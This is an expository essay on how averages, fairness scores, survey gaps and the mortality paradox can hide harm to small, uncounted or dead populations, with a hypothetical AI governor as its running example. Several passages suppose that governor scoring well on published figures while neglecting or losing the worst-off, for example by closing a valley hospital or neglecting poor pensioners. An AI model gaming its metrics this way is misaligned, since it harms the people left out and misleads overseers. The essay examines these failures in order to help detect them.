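Many decisions about benefits and services start from a prediction, such as a person's risk of falling ill. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the people to whom it gives a risk of 10 per cent, about 10 per cent do fall ill. A predictor can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for a minority. Suppose 1,000 people get a predicted risk of 10 per cent and 100 of them fall ill, including 40 of the 100 who speak a small language and 60 of the other 900. The speakers' actual risk is 40 per cent, four times the prediction, so a clinic that plans by the predictions will send them too little help.

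*Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping ones. The training procedure searches for a group and a risk level at which the predictions are off, corrects them, and searches again until it finds no more large errors. It depends on the same kind of search that Kearns and colleagues showed to be hard in the worst case. Nobody has to guess beforehand which combination of traits will turn out to matter, although somebody still has to choose and record the traits. (Other methods build guarantees for groups into the training of AI systems.)

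Multicalibration is a partial remedy, because it makes the governor's predictions accurate but doesn't determine how the governor uses them. A multicalibrated system could correctly predict that closing the valley's hospital would double the death rate there, and a governor that maximised the population average could still close it.

### Turning many results into one score

An auditor who has results for hundreds of groups usually has to summarise them, and each summary has some of the same problems as an average. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) study these summaries, which they call *meta-metrics*, in *Beyond Base Metric*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness in computing systems. To build a meta-metric, an auditor has to decide whether to compare groups with each other or with the mean, how to combine the gaps, and whether some gaps should count for more.

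The usual measure of disparity is the largest gap between any two groups. Monnier and colleagues constructed four patterns in which the best-served of four groups scores 0.9 and the worst-served scores 0.1. In one pattern the scores are evenly spaced, in another three groups have the same score and the fourth differs, and in another two groups do well and two do badly. The largest gap is 0.8 in all four patterns, so this measure can't be used to distinguish them.

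They also trained seven standard models to predict people's incomes from US census data, and compared them over ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one score. One ranked first when judged by its largest gap, but last by every score that counted the gaps above a threshold. In random examples, the scores also agreed less with eight groups than with four. A government that can choose its score after seeing the results can therefore often choose a flattering one.

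To detect a single group cut off from the rest, Monnier and colleagues recommend either the largest distance from the mean or the share of pairs with a large gap. The share of pairs works much less well when there are many groups. With four groups, one isolated group produces a large gap in three of the six pairs. With the 100 groups in the running example, it produces a large gap in only 99 of 4,950 pairs, or 2 per cent. The largest distance from the mean remains about 91 points, however many groups there are.

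Weighting groups by sample size is arguably a choice between values as well as a technical matter. Giving small groups less weight reduces noise but gives less protection to people who are easy to overlook.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) deals with noise differently, by counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If a group's approval rate is 20 points below everyone else's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 35 points, the gap counts as 5 points. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero. One of the paper's tests had 228 groups averaging about 20 people.

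Ignoring noise can make a model's predictions much worse. On a small German credit dataset where almost no gap was statistically certain, training a model to close the gaps anyway made its predictions about as good as answering "50 per cent" for everyone. But according to the paper, a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified, and then the method does nothing to reduce it. A score of zero therefore means that the data aren't enough to prove any unfairness. The final score is also an average over groups, so when there are 228 groups, a severe disparity in one of them adds less than half a per cent of its size to the score.

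### Dissenters have no census category

Breaking figures down works best when the harmed people share a trait recorded before the harm. Critics of the governor may share no such trait, only the way the state treats them. If they make up the same proportion of every recorded group, comparing those groups will not reveal the harm.

Group comparisons are limited by their purpose as well as by the data. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) observes that most theories of justice concern what individuals should receive. Group tests check only whether failures to give people what they should receive fall more heavily on some groups than on others, so they miss failures that fall evenly on all recorded groups.

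A group made up of everyone who lost a permit did badly by definition, so its existence proves nothing. To show punishment, an analyst needs a sign of dissent that came before the treatment, such as a signature on an open letter. Suppose 2,000 doctors sign a letter against the governor, and 60 of them lose their licences in the following year. If similar doctors who didn't sign lose theirs at a rate of 0.2 per cent, about four losses would be normal, and chance can't explain the other 56. But punishing only the letter's organiser might frighten the rest just as well, and somebody would have to read that doctor's file to detect it, because no comparison of rates would reveal it.

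The records that would show such treatment mostly exist, but not in statistical offices:

| Treatment | Official record | Who holds it | Traces elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | Custody registers, court lists | Police, prisons, courts | Defence lawyers, families |
| Withdrawn benefit | Payment history, reasons for stopping | Benefits agency | The claimant's letters and bank statements |
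| Refused permit | Applications and decisions, with dates | Licensing office | Applicants, professional associations |
| Travel ban | Border watch list | Interior ministry | People turned back at the airport |

These registers avoid the sampling problem because they cover every case instead of one person in a few hundred. They have to include undecided applications, since an office can punish somebody by never answering. But an AI governor would run the agencies that hold the registers, so an outside observer needs a legal right to inspect them or enough evidence from other sources to check them against.

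The comparison also needs a list of critics, which is dangerous to have. As one precaution, the letter's organisers could give the names to an independent court or ombudsman, who would match them against the registers and publish only the two rates.

### The conflict with privacy

Finer breakdowns make it easier to identify people. If a table shows that one disabled man aged 40 to 49 in a certain village has lost his benefit, his neighbours can work out who he is. Statistical offices therefore often withhold small counts, or alter them by rounding or adding random error. Suppose an office withholds any count below five, and three people in each of 400 towns lose their benefits after a protest. All 400 local entries would be blank, even though 1,200 people were affected. Random error also distorts small counts most, because an error of five hardly matters in a count of 3,000 but makes a count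 of three useless.

Some of the most important traits are missing from the data. France's census, for example, does not collect data on ethnicity or religion. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or health, with some exceptions. There is a strong reason for such rules, because data that help an honest auditor discover persecution can also help a persecutor carry it out. Dutch population registers recorded religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews.

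The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended its AI Act with effect from July 2026, loosened the restriction for bias testing. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the old exception covered only companies providing high-risk AI systems. The new Article 4a extends it to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, which can include public authorities. The Omnibus's preamble gives the example of tools for assessing public permit and licence applications, where bias can prevent some groups from using public services.

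Testers may use sensitive data to test for bias only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep other parties from seeing them, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Despite these strict conditions, the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, lists sensitive data among the areas where the law "weakens or complicates" safeguards.

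The new article has a different weakness when used to judge a governor. It permits the newly covered organisations to test for bias but states that they don't have to. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to look for bias, but the same law postponed that duty to December 2027 at the earliest. The ban on access by other parties protects the people in the data, but it also prevents an outside auditor from relying on this exception to obtain the data and repeat the test. An authority could therefore test its own permit system, find no bias, and delete the data as the law requires.

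The article covers sensitive data, including political opinions, so an authority could in principle use it to check whether its permit system disadvantages critics, but the authority would first need to know who the critics are.

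## People who are never counted

Suppose the last block in the running example consists of people without papers, and the statistical office draws its surveys from an address register that omits them. The office interviews people in the other 99 blocks, records their answers correctly and finds that everyone it interviewed is at 102.

| Measure | Published figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 102 | 101.08 |
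| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.009 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, γ = 2 | 102 | 93.41 |
| Lowest level (maximin) | 102 | 10 |

The governor succeeds on every published figure, but it would have failed on two of the measures if the survey had reached everyone. The published average is wrong by less than one point, while the published lowest level is wrong by 92. Breaking the results down by district, sex or age would still show 102 for every group. A larger sample wouldn't help either, because people who aren't on the register can't be selected.

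### How far off the figures could be

An analyst who knows roughly how many people are missing can work out the largest possible error in each figure. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which assumes nothing about the missing people except that their scores lie somewhere on the scale. If a share *p* of the population is missing, then

true average = (1 − p) × (average of people surveyed) + p × (average of people missing)

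Suppose a survey scores well-being from 0 to 100, the people surveyed average 80, and the survey misses 3 per cent of the population. The true average is 77.6 (0.97 × 80) if all the missing people are at 0 and 80.6 if they are all at 100, so the analyst knows it to within 3 points without surveying any of them.

When a survey misses people, the lowest score is much less certain than the average. If the lowest score in the survey is 35, the true minimum could be anything from 0 to 35. Finding most of the missing people hardly narrows that range. If only one person in ten million were still missing, the analyst would know the average almost exactly, but that person's score could be 0.

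Measures that give some extra weight to the worse-off fall in between. Suppose everyone in the survey scores 80. With γ at 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent lies between 75.3 and 80.6. With γ at 1 or more, it could be anywhere from 0 to about 80.5, because one person at zero brings the result to zero. An incomplete survey therefore does the most damage to the measures that best detect harm to a few people.

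Statistical offices usually deal with gaps by *weighting*. If young men seldom answer, the office counts each one who does as, say, one and a half people. This works when the men who answer live much like those who don't. It fails for the abandoned block because it assumes that the missing people are doing as well as everyone else, which is what an observer wants to check. Only information about the missing people can narrow the range for the lowest level. Interviews with a few dozen of them would reveal more about the worst-off than another million interviews with people on the register.

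### Who household surveys leave out

A count can realistically miss 3 per cent of a population. Carr-Hill (2013), in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*, listed six groups that household surveys in developing countries tend to miss. The surveys usually exclude homeless people, people in institutions, and nomads and other mobile people by design. In practice, they also reach too few people in unstable households, slums and dangerous areas. Carr-Hill estimated that the sampling frames of such surveys, and many censuses, missed 250 million people worldwide, about 3.5 per cent of humanity at the time. He argued that these groups include a large share of the very poorest.

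Other publications give different totals. Chávez Villegas and Samman (2015), in *Exclusion in household surveys*, put the number at 300 to 350 million, at least 45 per cent of whom were missing by design. They cite Carr-Hill's article for this figure, so it isn't a separate estimate. They add that it leaves out homeless people, unstable households and dangerous areas. Carr-Hill (2015), in *Non-Household Populations*, kept to "at least 250 million" and added about half a million of the poorest people in the United Kingdom. These figures are all more than ten years old, and nobody can check them against a complete list.

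Some of the reasons for the gap are practical. Most surveys choose a set of areas and then choose households within them, so they miss anybody who doesn't live in a household. Counts also depend on how a country defines homelessness. Chávez Villegas and Samman compare Bangladesh, which counted about 32,000 homeless people in 1999, with Egypt, which counted 8.1 million in 1996. Egypt included people living in shacks, on rooftops and in cemeteries, whereas Bangladesh counted only people with no dwelling. Countries that provide services for homeless people also tend to have higher and more accurate counts, so a government can look worse because it counts more carefully.

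Other reasons are political. Governments may prefer not to publish evidence of their own failures, and some deliberately keep a marginalised group out of the census. Chávez Villegas and Samman mention cases in Myanmar, Afghanistan and India, and note that the problem can be worse when officials or police do the counting. An agency's own records can also miss people, such as those who never manage to apply for a benefit because they can't use its website.

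Including the missing people changes some figures only slightly. In Belgium, 5.3 per cent of pensioners living at home received means-tested benefits, compared with 5.9 per cent of all pensioners, including those in care homes. Figures for the poorest can change far more. In surveys of cities in sub-Saharan Africa, 64 per cent of the poorest fifth of the population had access to piped water. According to Chávez Villegas and Samman, Carr-Hill calculated that this figure might fall to zero if the missing people were included.

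Survey designers usually take their sampling frames from a census, so people the census misses may also be missing from surveys for the next ten years. Around a third of the world's people were not counted in the latest round of censuses, according to the geographer Andrew Tatem in *From Missing Censuses to Smarter Decisions* (2026), published by WorldPop, the population-mapping group he directs at the University of Southampton. Espey, Tatem and Thomson write in *Disappearing people* that wars prevented some censuses and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many more. As of July 2024, 24 countries with about a quarter of the world's population between them had held a census but not published the results. South Africa's 2022 census may have missed up to 31 per cent of the population.

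Even the figure for how many people a census missed can hide a larger undercount in a small group. In 2000, the net undercount in the United States was 0.1 per cent, according to a table in Pettit's *Invisible Men* (2012). But the census missed 2.8 per cent of Black Americans and overcounted everyone else by 1.2 per cent, so the two errors mostly cancelled out in the total.

### Prisoners in American statistics

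The sociologist Becky Pettit writes mainly about how American surveys omit prisoners. The Current Population Survey, a monthly survey used for many official statistics on work and schooling, covers only people living in households. This mattered little when few people were in prison. But by the late 2000s, American prisons and jails held more than 2.3 million people, about 1 per cent of adults.

In 2008, the survey put the high-school dropout rate among young Black men at 13.5 per cent. Pettit, in *How U.S. Social Indicators Are Skewed*, found that it was 19 per cent with inmates included. The book's tables show where the difference comes from. Of Black men aged 20 to 34, 11.4 per cent were behind bars, and 61.8 per cent of those inmates hadn't finished high school or earned an equivalent certificate. The combined rate is therefore

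0.886 × 13.5 + 0.114 × 61.8 ≈ 19.0 per cent

The omission also created an illusion of progress. In the household data, the gap between Black and white dropout rates had narrowed to 6.3 percentage points by 2008. With inmates included, it was about 11 points, roughly what it had been since the early 1990s. Researchers had also puzzled over the apparently high turnout among poorly educated young Black men, but the surveys had left out many of the men least likely to vote. Pettit found that 20.4 per cent of young Black men who had dropped out of school voted in 2008, almost the same as the 20.7 per cent in 1980.

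Bruce Western had found the same pattern in employment. According to household surveys, 29.9 per cent of Black men aged 22 to 30 who had never been to college were out of work in 2000, near the end of a long economic boom. In *Incarceration and Invisible Inequality*, Western (2004) included inmates, and the figure rose to 42.1 per cent. He counts prisoners as jobless even though some of them work, arguing that prison jobs carry no right to a minimum wage, don't improve an inmate's standard of living, and can't be quit to look for something better.

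These results complicate the advice to break figures down by group, because household surveys leave out prisoners, and prisoners were a larger share of the worse-off groups. They were about 1 per cent of all adults, 11 per cent of young Black men and 37 per cent of young Black men who had not finished high school. For this last group, a household survey alone would leave a range of 37 percentage points for any rate, such as the share in good health, because anywhere from none to all of the prisoners could be in good health.

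Prisoners are comparatively easy to count because the state knows where they are. Pettit and Western could correct the figures by combining household surveys with the justice department's data on inmates, but nobody holds a similar register of undocumented people.

### Are rural people missing or only misplaced?

It can be hard to tell whether a dataset omits people or puts them in the wrong place. This distinction was central to a recent dispute about rural populations in *gridded population datasets*, which divide the world into small squares, often 100 metres or a kilometre across, and estimate how many people live in each. Their makers generally divide census totals for larger areas among the squares, often using satellite images of buildings or lights at night. Planners use the results to decide where to put clinics and how many vaccines to send.

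*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) checked five population datasets against counts of people displaced by dams. When a dam floods a valley, the authorities have to move the residents, and they usually count them carefully in order to pay compensation. The study took the reported numbers for 307 dams completed since 1980 in 35 countries, and compared them with the number of people each dataset placed in the future reservoir area five to nine years before the dam was finished. The datasets fell short of the reported numbers by 53 to 84 per cent.

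Because the datasets rely on censuses, Láng-Ritter and colleagues suggested that censuses might be missing many rural people too. Newspapers reported that Earth could have billions more people than anyone had thought. *Billions uncounted?* (Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the study's claim about rural people, taken literally, would mean that 1 to 2.6 billion people had gone uncounted.

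Several researchers who make such datasets, including Tatem, replied that the study had treated people as missing when the datasets had only put them in the wrong place. Uhl, Thomson and colleagues explain in *Reply to*, a response to the article, that the models treat lakes and rivers as unchanging and don't detect buildings that have since been flooded or demolished. A model can therefore place a flooded village's residents in nearby squares, even on a map for a year when the village still existed. Uhl and colleagues estimate that reservoirs cause such errors for less than 2 per cent of the world's rural people. According to WorldPop, the differences between datasets largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the water's edge.

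This explains why reservoirs are a poor test of the datasets as a whole. But the reply doesn't show that the censuses are complete. If the datasets all start from the same census, they can agree about a district and all be wrong.

Koebe and colleagues made three further objections. First, some residents leave long before the dam is finished. At the Brombachsee in Germany, the authorities bought up the settlements soon after the project began, and it took almost thirty years to complete. Second, some reservoirs displaced so few people that percentages mean little. Only about 13 people lived in the area of the Rothsee, another German reservoir, so an estimate of 7 would be nearly 50 per cent too low. Third, 203 of the 307 dams are in China. Without them, the shortfall in one dataset shrinks from 67 to 12 per cent, while WorldPop's grows from 53 to 71 per cent.

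Tiny reservoirs such as the Rothsee hardly affect the main figures, because Láng-Ritter and colleagues calculated them by adding up everyone at all the dams. They also repeated the analysis with maps from ten to fourteen years before the dams were completed and got similar results, though this wouldn't solve the problem at the Brombachsee. The objection about China's dominance is harder to dismiss. The researchers acknowledged that their dams were not a representative sample of rural areas and that their data ended in 2010.

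In November 2026, the researchers added a note to Aalto University's press release about their work, *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*. They wrote that the study doesn't quantify the effect on the world total, and that people mapped to the wrong place may still have been counted.

The evidence therefore shows that a map can have the right total for a district and be badly wrong about a village, though it doesn't show that half of the world's rural people are uncounted. An error like this makes no difference to the national average, but it can matter a great deal to the villagers. A governor that uses the map to choose where to build a clinic may build it several kilometres from where people live. A survey team that uses the map as its sampling frame will never visit the village if the map shows its squares as empty.

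### Estimating how many people are missing

Researchers can estimate the size of a missing group without listing everyone in it. One method, called *bottom-up* estimation, needs no national census. Field teams count the residents of a sample of small areas, and a statistical model relates those counts to features visible in satellite images, especially buildings. The model then predicts the population of places where nobody has counted, with a range of uncertainty for each. WorldPop's *New Ways to Count Populations When the Census Falls Short* (2026) lists Burkina Faso, Mali, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan and Colombia among the countries that have used such methods.

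The method assumes that buildings that look alike hold similar numbers of people. This assumption can fail where displaced families crowd into a few houses, or where residents have fled but their houses still stand. Forest can also hide an entire settlement. Even an accurate estimate of a village's population doesn't show whether its people have enough to eat. According to WorldPop, AI has made these models more powerful, but Tatem warned in October 2026 that reliable data to train and check them are becoming scarcer in many places.

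*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two lists. It takes its name from biologists, who catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch are marked. Suppose a clinic has the names of 400 people without papers in a city, a legal-aid office has 300, and 60 names are on both lists. The clinic knows 60 of the legal-aid office's 300 clients, or one in five. If it also knows one in five of everyone without papers, the total is

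400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two lists together contain 640 different people, so an estimated 1,360 are on neither. The estimated total of 2,000 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1,600 to 2,400, which accounts only for chance.

The calculation assumes that the same people were in the city when both lists were made, that the analyst matches the names correctly, and that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. Small failures can change the answer a lot. If different spellings hide 12 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises to 2,500. If the clinic sends many of its patients to the legal-aid office, so that 120 names are on both lists, the estimate falls to 1,000.

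The most serious problem is that the same people may avoid both lists. Suppose another 1,000 people are too afraid of the authorities to give anyone their names. The lists would still contain 400 and 300 names, with 60 on both, and the estimate would still be 2,000, although the true number would be 3,000. The confidence interval wouldn't widen either, because it accounts only for random error.

Adding a third list helps somewhat. People can then appear in seven combinations, from one list only to all three, and an analyst can use these to detect links between the lists, such as the clinic's referrals. But any estimate of how many people are on no list still depends on an assumption about how they resemble the people who are listed, and the lists can't confirm that assumption.

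Census offices use the same principle to check their own work. After the census, they send interviewers to a sample of areas to see how many of the people there were counted. The estimate that South Africa's census missed up to 31 per cent of the population comes from a survey of this kind. Pettit reports that researchers explain the undercount of Black Americans partly by distrust of government, but more often by frequent moves, homelessness and crowded city housing. The interviewers may find people in those situations just as hard to reach, so the official estimate of the undercount may be too low.

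Capture-recapture estimates how many people are missing from a count. That estimate can supply the share *p* in the formula for the average, but the lowest level remains unknown until somebody finds the missing people and asks how they are doing.

### Asking people who are afraid to answer

Other people are in the sampling frame and answer the door, but are afraid to tell the truth. A *list experiment* lets them answer without saying which statements are true of them. The researcher randomly splits the sample in half. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other half sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "An official has threatened me because of something I said." People in both halves say only *how many* of the statements are true of them.

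If the average answer is 2.02 in the first half and 2.10 in the second, the difference suggests that 8 per cent of people have received a threat. Nobody, including the interviewer, knows which people they are. The method assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others, and that they count honestly. It doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because an answer of five reveals that they were threatened. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

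This protection makes the results very imprecise, because ordinary differences in who owns a bicycle add noise to the estimate. Individual answers typically have a standard deviation of about 1. With 1,000 people in each half, the 95 per cent margin of error is then nearly 9 percentage points, so an estimate of 8 per cent would be compatible with no threats. If people answered a direct question honestly, the same 2,000 interviews would give a margin of just over 1 point.

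List experiments are therefore useful for harms that affect a large part of the population, such as widespread bribery or intimidation. They can't measure harm to a group as small as the one in the running example, because estimating a rate of 1 per cent to within half a point would take more than 600,000 interviews. The method also depends on trust, because people who suspect that the governor is recording their answers may give a safe number however the survey is designed.

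### Surveys and questions that governments have dropped

Some gaps in the data are new. The Demographic and Health Surveys have collected data on births, deaths and health in some 90 countries since the 1980s, mostly with American money. In February 2025, the Trump administration ended this funding. Jerving (2026) reported in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that the administration cancelled a contract worth $236.8 million and stopped more than two dozen surveys already under way.

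The programme survived in a smaller form. According to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), the Gates Foundation contributed $39 million, and 15 surveys were in progress by May 2026, but the grant ends in 2028 and nobody has yet found a permanent replacement. The surveys supplied 57 per cent of the data on under-five deaths that the United Nations used for the least developed countries in its 2024 population estimates. As household surveys, they were never a good way to find Carr-Hill's missing groups, but without them demographers would have almost no data for some countries.

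A government can also keep a survey but drop a question. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) found that American federal agencies removed at least one question about sexual orientation or gender identity from about 360 data collections between January 2025 and January 2026. They removed a question about gender identity from 338 of these, largely because of an executive order stating that the government would not recognise transgender identities. Agencies made most of the changes through requests they classed as "non-substantive", without seeking public comment.

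One of these collections is the National Crime Victimization Survey, which records crimes that people never reported to the police. The Justice Department reversed its decision to remove questions about hate crimes against transgender people, according to the League of Women Voters (2025), but it still removed the question about gender identity. The Williams Institute's *Erasure of Anti-Trans Violence Data in the United States* (2026) points out that researchers can no longer identify transgender people in the sample. They can still take part, and their experiences still count towards the average, but nobody can calculate how often they are victims of crime.

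The US Department of Agriculture has ended the annual household food security reports it had used to measure hunger for thirty years. It called them redundant, costly and politicised, and argued that food insecurity had barely changed despite a large rise in spending on food aid (USDA, 2025). The last report found that 13.7 per cent of households had struggled to get enough food at some point in the year, the highest share in a decade, according to To Vima's *Trump Cuts Food Survey, Raising Hunger Data Concerns* (2026).

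The reports ended as the government was tightening food stamp rules, and about 4.7 million people have since lost that benefit. Other organisations still survey hunger, but researchers told To Vima that these surveys have less coverage, are harder to compare with earlier years and are particularly weak on children. Maine's legislature voted in March 2026 to create a yearly survey, which may show what happens to hungry families there but not in other states.

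## People who die, leave or are removed from the count

A survey can also include the worst-off one year and lose them later. Suppose the statistical office does reach the abandoned block in the running example and publishes its level of 10. Over the next few years everyone in the block dies, emigrates or goes to prison, and nothing changes in the other 99 blocks. The published average rises from 101.08 to 102. With a poverty line of 50, the poverty rate falls from 1 per cent to zero, and the lowest level rises from 10 to 102. The published figures would be the same if the governor had raised the whole block to 102.

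The arithmetic works in any population. If *n* people have an average level of μ and someone at level *x* disappears, the average changes by

(μ − x) / (n − 1)

which is a rise whenever that person was below average. If *q* of the *n* people are poor and one of them disappears, the poverty rate goes from q/n to (q − 1)/(n − 1), which is lower unless everybody was poor. The minimum moves up to the next-lowest level. When the block at 10 disappears, measures that give extra weight to the worse-off rise even more than the average does.

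Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, cite Tyler Cowen's remark that anyone who wants to maximise average well-being must recommend the death of everyone below the average. Those deaths would raise the average and put new people below it, so the recommendation would repeat until only the happiest were left. Adding up well-being instead of averaging it removes this incentive, because the death of anyone with a life worth living lowers the total. But a governor could then raise the total by filling the country with people whose lives were barely worth living, an implication Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

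### Ways to leave the figures

People who die drop out of every survey of the living, and people who go into exile drop out of the national population. A critic who escapes to a safe country may be better off and a labourer whom the police drive over the border is worse off, but each departure raises the national average if the person was below it. Household surveys leave out prisoners, and Pettit showed that this made American statistics exaggerate the progress of young Black men.

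Officials can also remove people from a count by reclassifying them, even if they haven't left. If officials cancel a family's residence permit, the family drops out of figures for legal residents. If they move jobseekers to a list of people unfit for work, unemployment falls. A border change can have a similar effect. *Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) estimated the share of France's population missing through early death and found a sudden drop in 1919, because Alsace-Lorraine had just returned from German rule. France gained the region's living inhabitants, but the deaths there since 1870 stayed in German records.

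This can happen even if the governor isn't trying to get rid of anyone. If it closes the valley's only hospital, the valley's level falls and the national average dips. Then some of the sick die, others move abroad, and the average recovers. An observer who sees only the recovery can't tell whether the governor corrected its mistake.

### The mortality paradox

Kanbur and Mukherjee gave the name *mortality paradox* to the fact that standard poverty measures fall when poor people die. They compare two populations that are identical except that the poorest person in one of them dies after the first period. With some numbers added, suppose each has ten people and a poverty line of 50. Eight people have an income of 100, one has 40 and one has 20. These are the figures for the second period:

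| Measure | Everyone lives | The poorest person dies |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 86 | 93.3 |
| Lowest income | 20 | 40 |
| Poverty rate | 20% | 11% |
| Poverty gap | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Squared gap | 0.04 | 0.0044 |

The poverty gap and squared gap, both Foster-Greer-Thorbecke (FGT) measures, account for how poor people are, but here they fall proportionally even more than the poverty rate. *FGT Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière, 2013) shows that a death lowers an FGT measure only if the person who died contributed more to it than the average member of the population. If the person with 40 had died instead, the squared gap would have stayed at 0.04. The measures designed to be most sensitive to extreme poverty therefore improve most when the very poorest die.

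Averaging each person's poverty over a whole life doesn't solve the problem. The person with 20 was equally poor in every period of life, so the lifetime average is the same whether that life lasted one period or two.

Publishing life expectancy next to the poverty rate helps only for a time. *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) gives the example of a famine. In the famine year, life expectancy falls and an index that includes it gets worse. In later years, both statistics describe the survivors, who were better off to begin with.

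In Botswana, life expectancy fell from 63.6 to 45.6 years between 1990 and 2000 as HIV spread, while the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 33.6 to 29.5 per cent. Those figures don't show how much of the fall in poverty, if any, came from deaths among the poor. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere tried to isolate this effect in a study of American states. They estimate that a 1 per cent larger gap in mortality between income groups lowers the poverty rate among people aged 65 and over by 16 per cent. To separate cause from coincidence, they use differences in mortality that are associated with a state's average temperature. This method works only if temperature affects old-age poverty through mortality alone. That is doubtful because warm and cold states differ in many other ways, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

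### Keeping the dead in the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee propose continuing to count people after they die. They choose a normal length of life, such as 80 years, and measure poverty among everyone who would be alive today if they had all lived that long. Suppose a country has 80 people who aren't poor and live to 80, and 20 poor people who live to 40, and that each person who dies is replaced by one newborn with the same income. For every poor person alive, there is another who would be alive if they had lived to 80. The corrected population is therefore 120, of whom 40 are poor, so the poverty rate rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

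Somebody has to choose the normal length of life, and Kanbur and Mukherjee warn that the choice can change which population ranks as poorer. For example, suppose 20 per cent of the people in one region are poor and die at 60, while 15 per cent of those in another are poor and die at 55. Suppose also that the poor have exactly the poverty-line income while alive and count as having nothing after they die. With a normal life of 70 years, the poverty gap is 2.9 per cent in the first region and 3.2 per cent in the second. With a normal life of 80 years, the gaps are 5.0 and 4.7 per cent, so the first region now ranks as poorer.

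The dead also need an income. Lefebvre and colleagues discuss several possibilities, each with a different meaning:

- The income the person would have had. This corrects the count without treating death itself as a loss, but nobody can observe it.
- The person's last income. This is a practical substitute, and it means that a poor person's death neither raises nor lowers measured poverty.
- An income so low that the person would be indifferent between living on it and dying. This treats an early death as a form of severe poverty.

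The income assigned to the missing people affects measured poverty more than adding them to the count does. Using Belgian data on old-age poverty, Lefebvre and colleagues found that adding the missing people at their former incomes raised poverty rates by about one percentage point. Assigning them an income at which life is no better than death raised the rates by six or seven points.

They gave that very low income to everyone who died early, rich or poor. Kanbur and Mukherjee would instead give a rich person who dies early an income above the poverty line, so the death would not change measured poverty. This difference is serious when judging a governor. If the wealthy publisher died under house arrest, Kanbur and Mukherjee's measure would stay the same, while the Belgian study's stricter version would count one more person in poverty.

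A later comparison of 11 European countries by Lefebvre and colleagues found that the bias from missing people was generally larger for measures of the depth of poverty than for the poverty rate. They had no mortality tables by income for these countries, so they estimated them from education. In Estonia, 60-year-olds with only primary schooling could expect to live another 16.5 years, compared with 22.8 for those with higher education.

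### Adding lost years to years in poverty

Baland and colleagues reject measures that assign the dead the incomes they would have earned. They imagine a society where everyone is poor, and next year the women would escape poverty but the men would not. If all the women die, everyone left is poor, whereas if all the men die, nobody left is poor. Measures with assigned incomes typically rate these outcomes as equally bad, because they still count the dead. Baland and colleagues think the first is worse, since the same number of people die in each and the survivors are poorer.

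They measure both harms in years instead:

deprivation = (years in poverty + γ × years lost) / (years lived + years lost)

A person who is poor for a year adds one year in poverty. A person who dies before a chosen age adds all the years remaining until that age as lost years, counted in the year of death. The weight of a lost year relative to a year in poverty is γ.

Baland and colleagues applied this to 113 low- and middle-income countries, with an age threshold of 50 and γ set to 1. In 2015, people in these countries spent 703 million years in extreme poverty, and those who died early that year lost 402 million years of life. A measure that ignores early death therefore leaves out 36 per cent of the combined 1,105 million years. Baland and colleagues call this share a minimum because they chose a low threshold and a low weight. With a threshold of 80, the measure would leave out more than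 60 per cent. Deaths of young children accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the lost years.

Baland and colleagues also consider a more familiar index, which averages the poverty rate and the share of people who have died early. In their example, two of four people are poor, and the index is 0.25. If one of the two dies, the index worsens to 0.29, but if both die, it returns to 0.25, so the second death counts as an improvement. This happens because the poverty rate covers only the living, while the share who died early covers the dead as well. An index that gives lost years and poor years the same denominator and weight has the same value in all three cases, so the governor gains nothing from either death.

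The value judgements are in the choice of γ and the threshold. Baland and colleagues argue that γ should be at least 1, so that losing a year of life counts as at least as bad as spending it in poverty, because very few poor young people choose to die. Suicide is an imperfect test, since people may stay alive for their children's sake or out of fear. But a γ below 1 would imply that keeping a poor child alive for another year made the world worse, which is much harder to accept.

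If the age threshold is 50, a poor person who dies at 70 is counted as losing no years of life and also drops out of the count of the poor. The mortality paradox therefore still applies to deaths above the threshold, and a governor could improve its score by neglecting poor pensioners. *From Lifespan Inequality to Lifespan Inequity* bases its threshold on the most common age at death, which would usually be much higher than 50.

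Botswana shows how much this can matter. On Baland and colleagues' measure, deprivation there was roughly the same in 2001 as in 1990. Baland has since helped develop *poverty-adjusted life expectancy*, which in its simplest form is life expectancy multiplied by the share of people who aren't poor. In Botswana, this would have fallen from about 42 years in 1990 to 32 in 2000. One likely reason is that HIV killed many adults in their thirties and forties, who lost few years before the first measure's age threshold of 50.

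### Systems that learn from the people who stay

A machine-learning system can lose people in much the same way. If it serves some users badly, they leave, and the next version is trained on data from those who stayed. An AI governor's citizens can't leave as easily as an app's users, but they can stop applying for a benefit whose website keeps misreading their answers.

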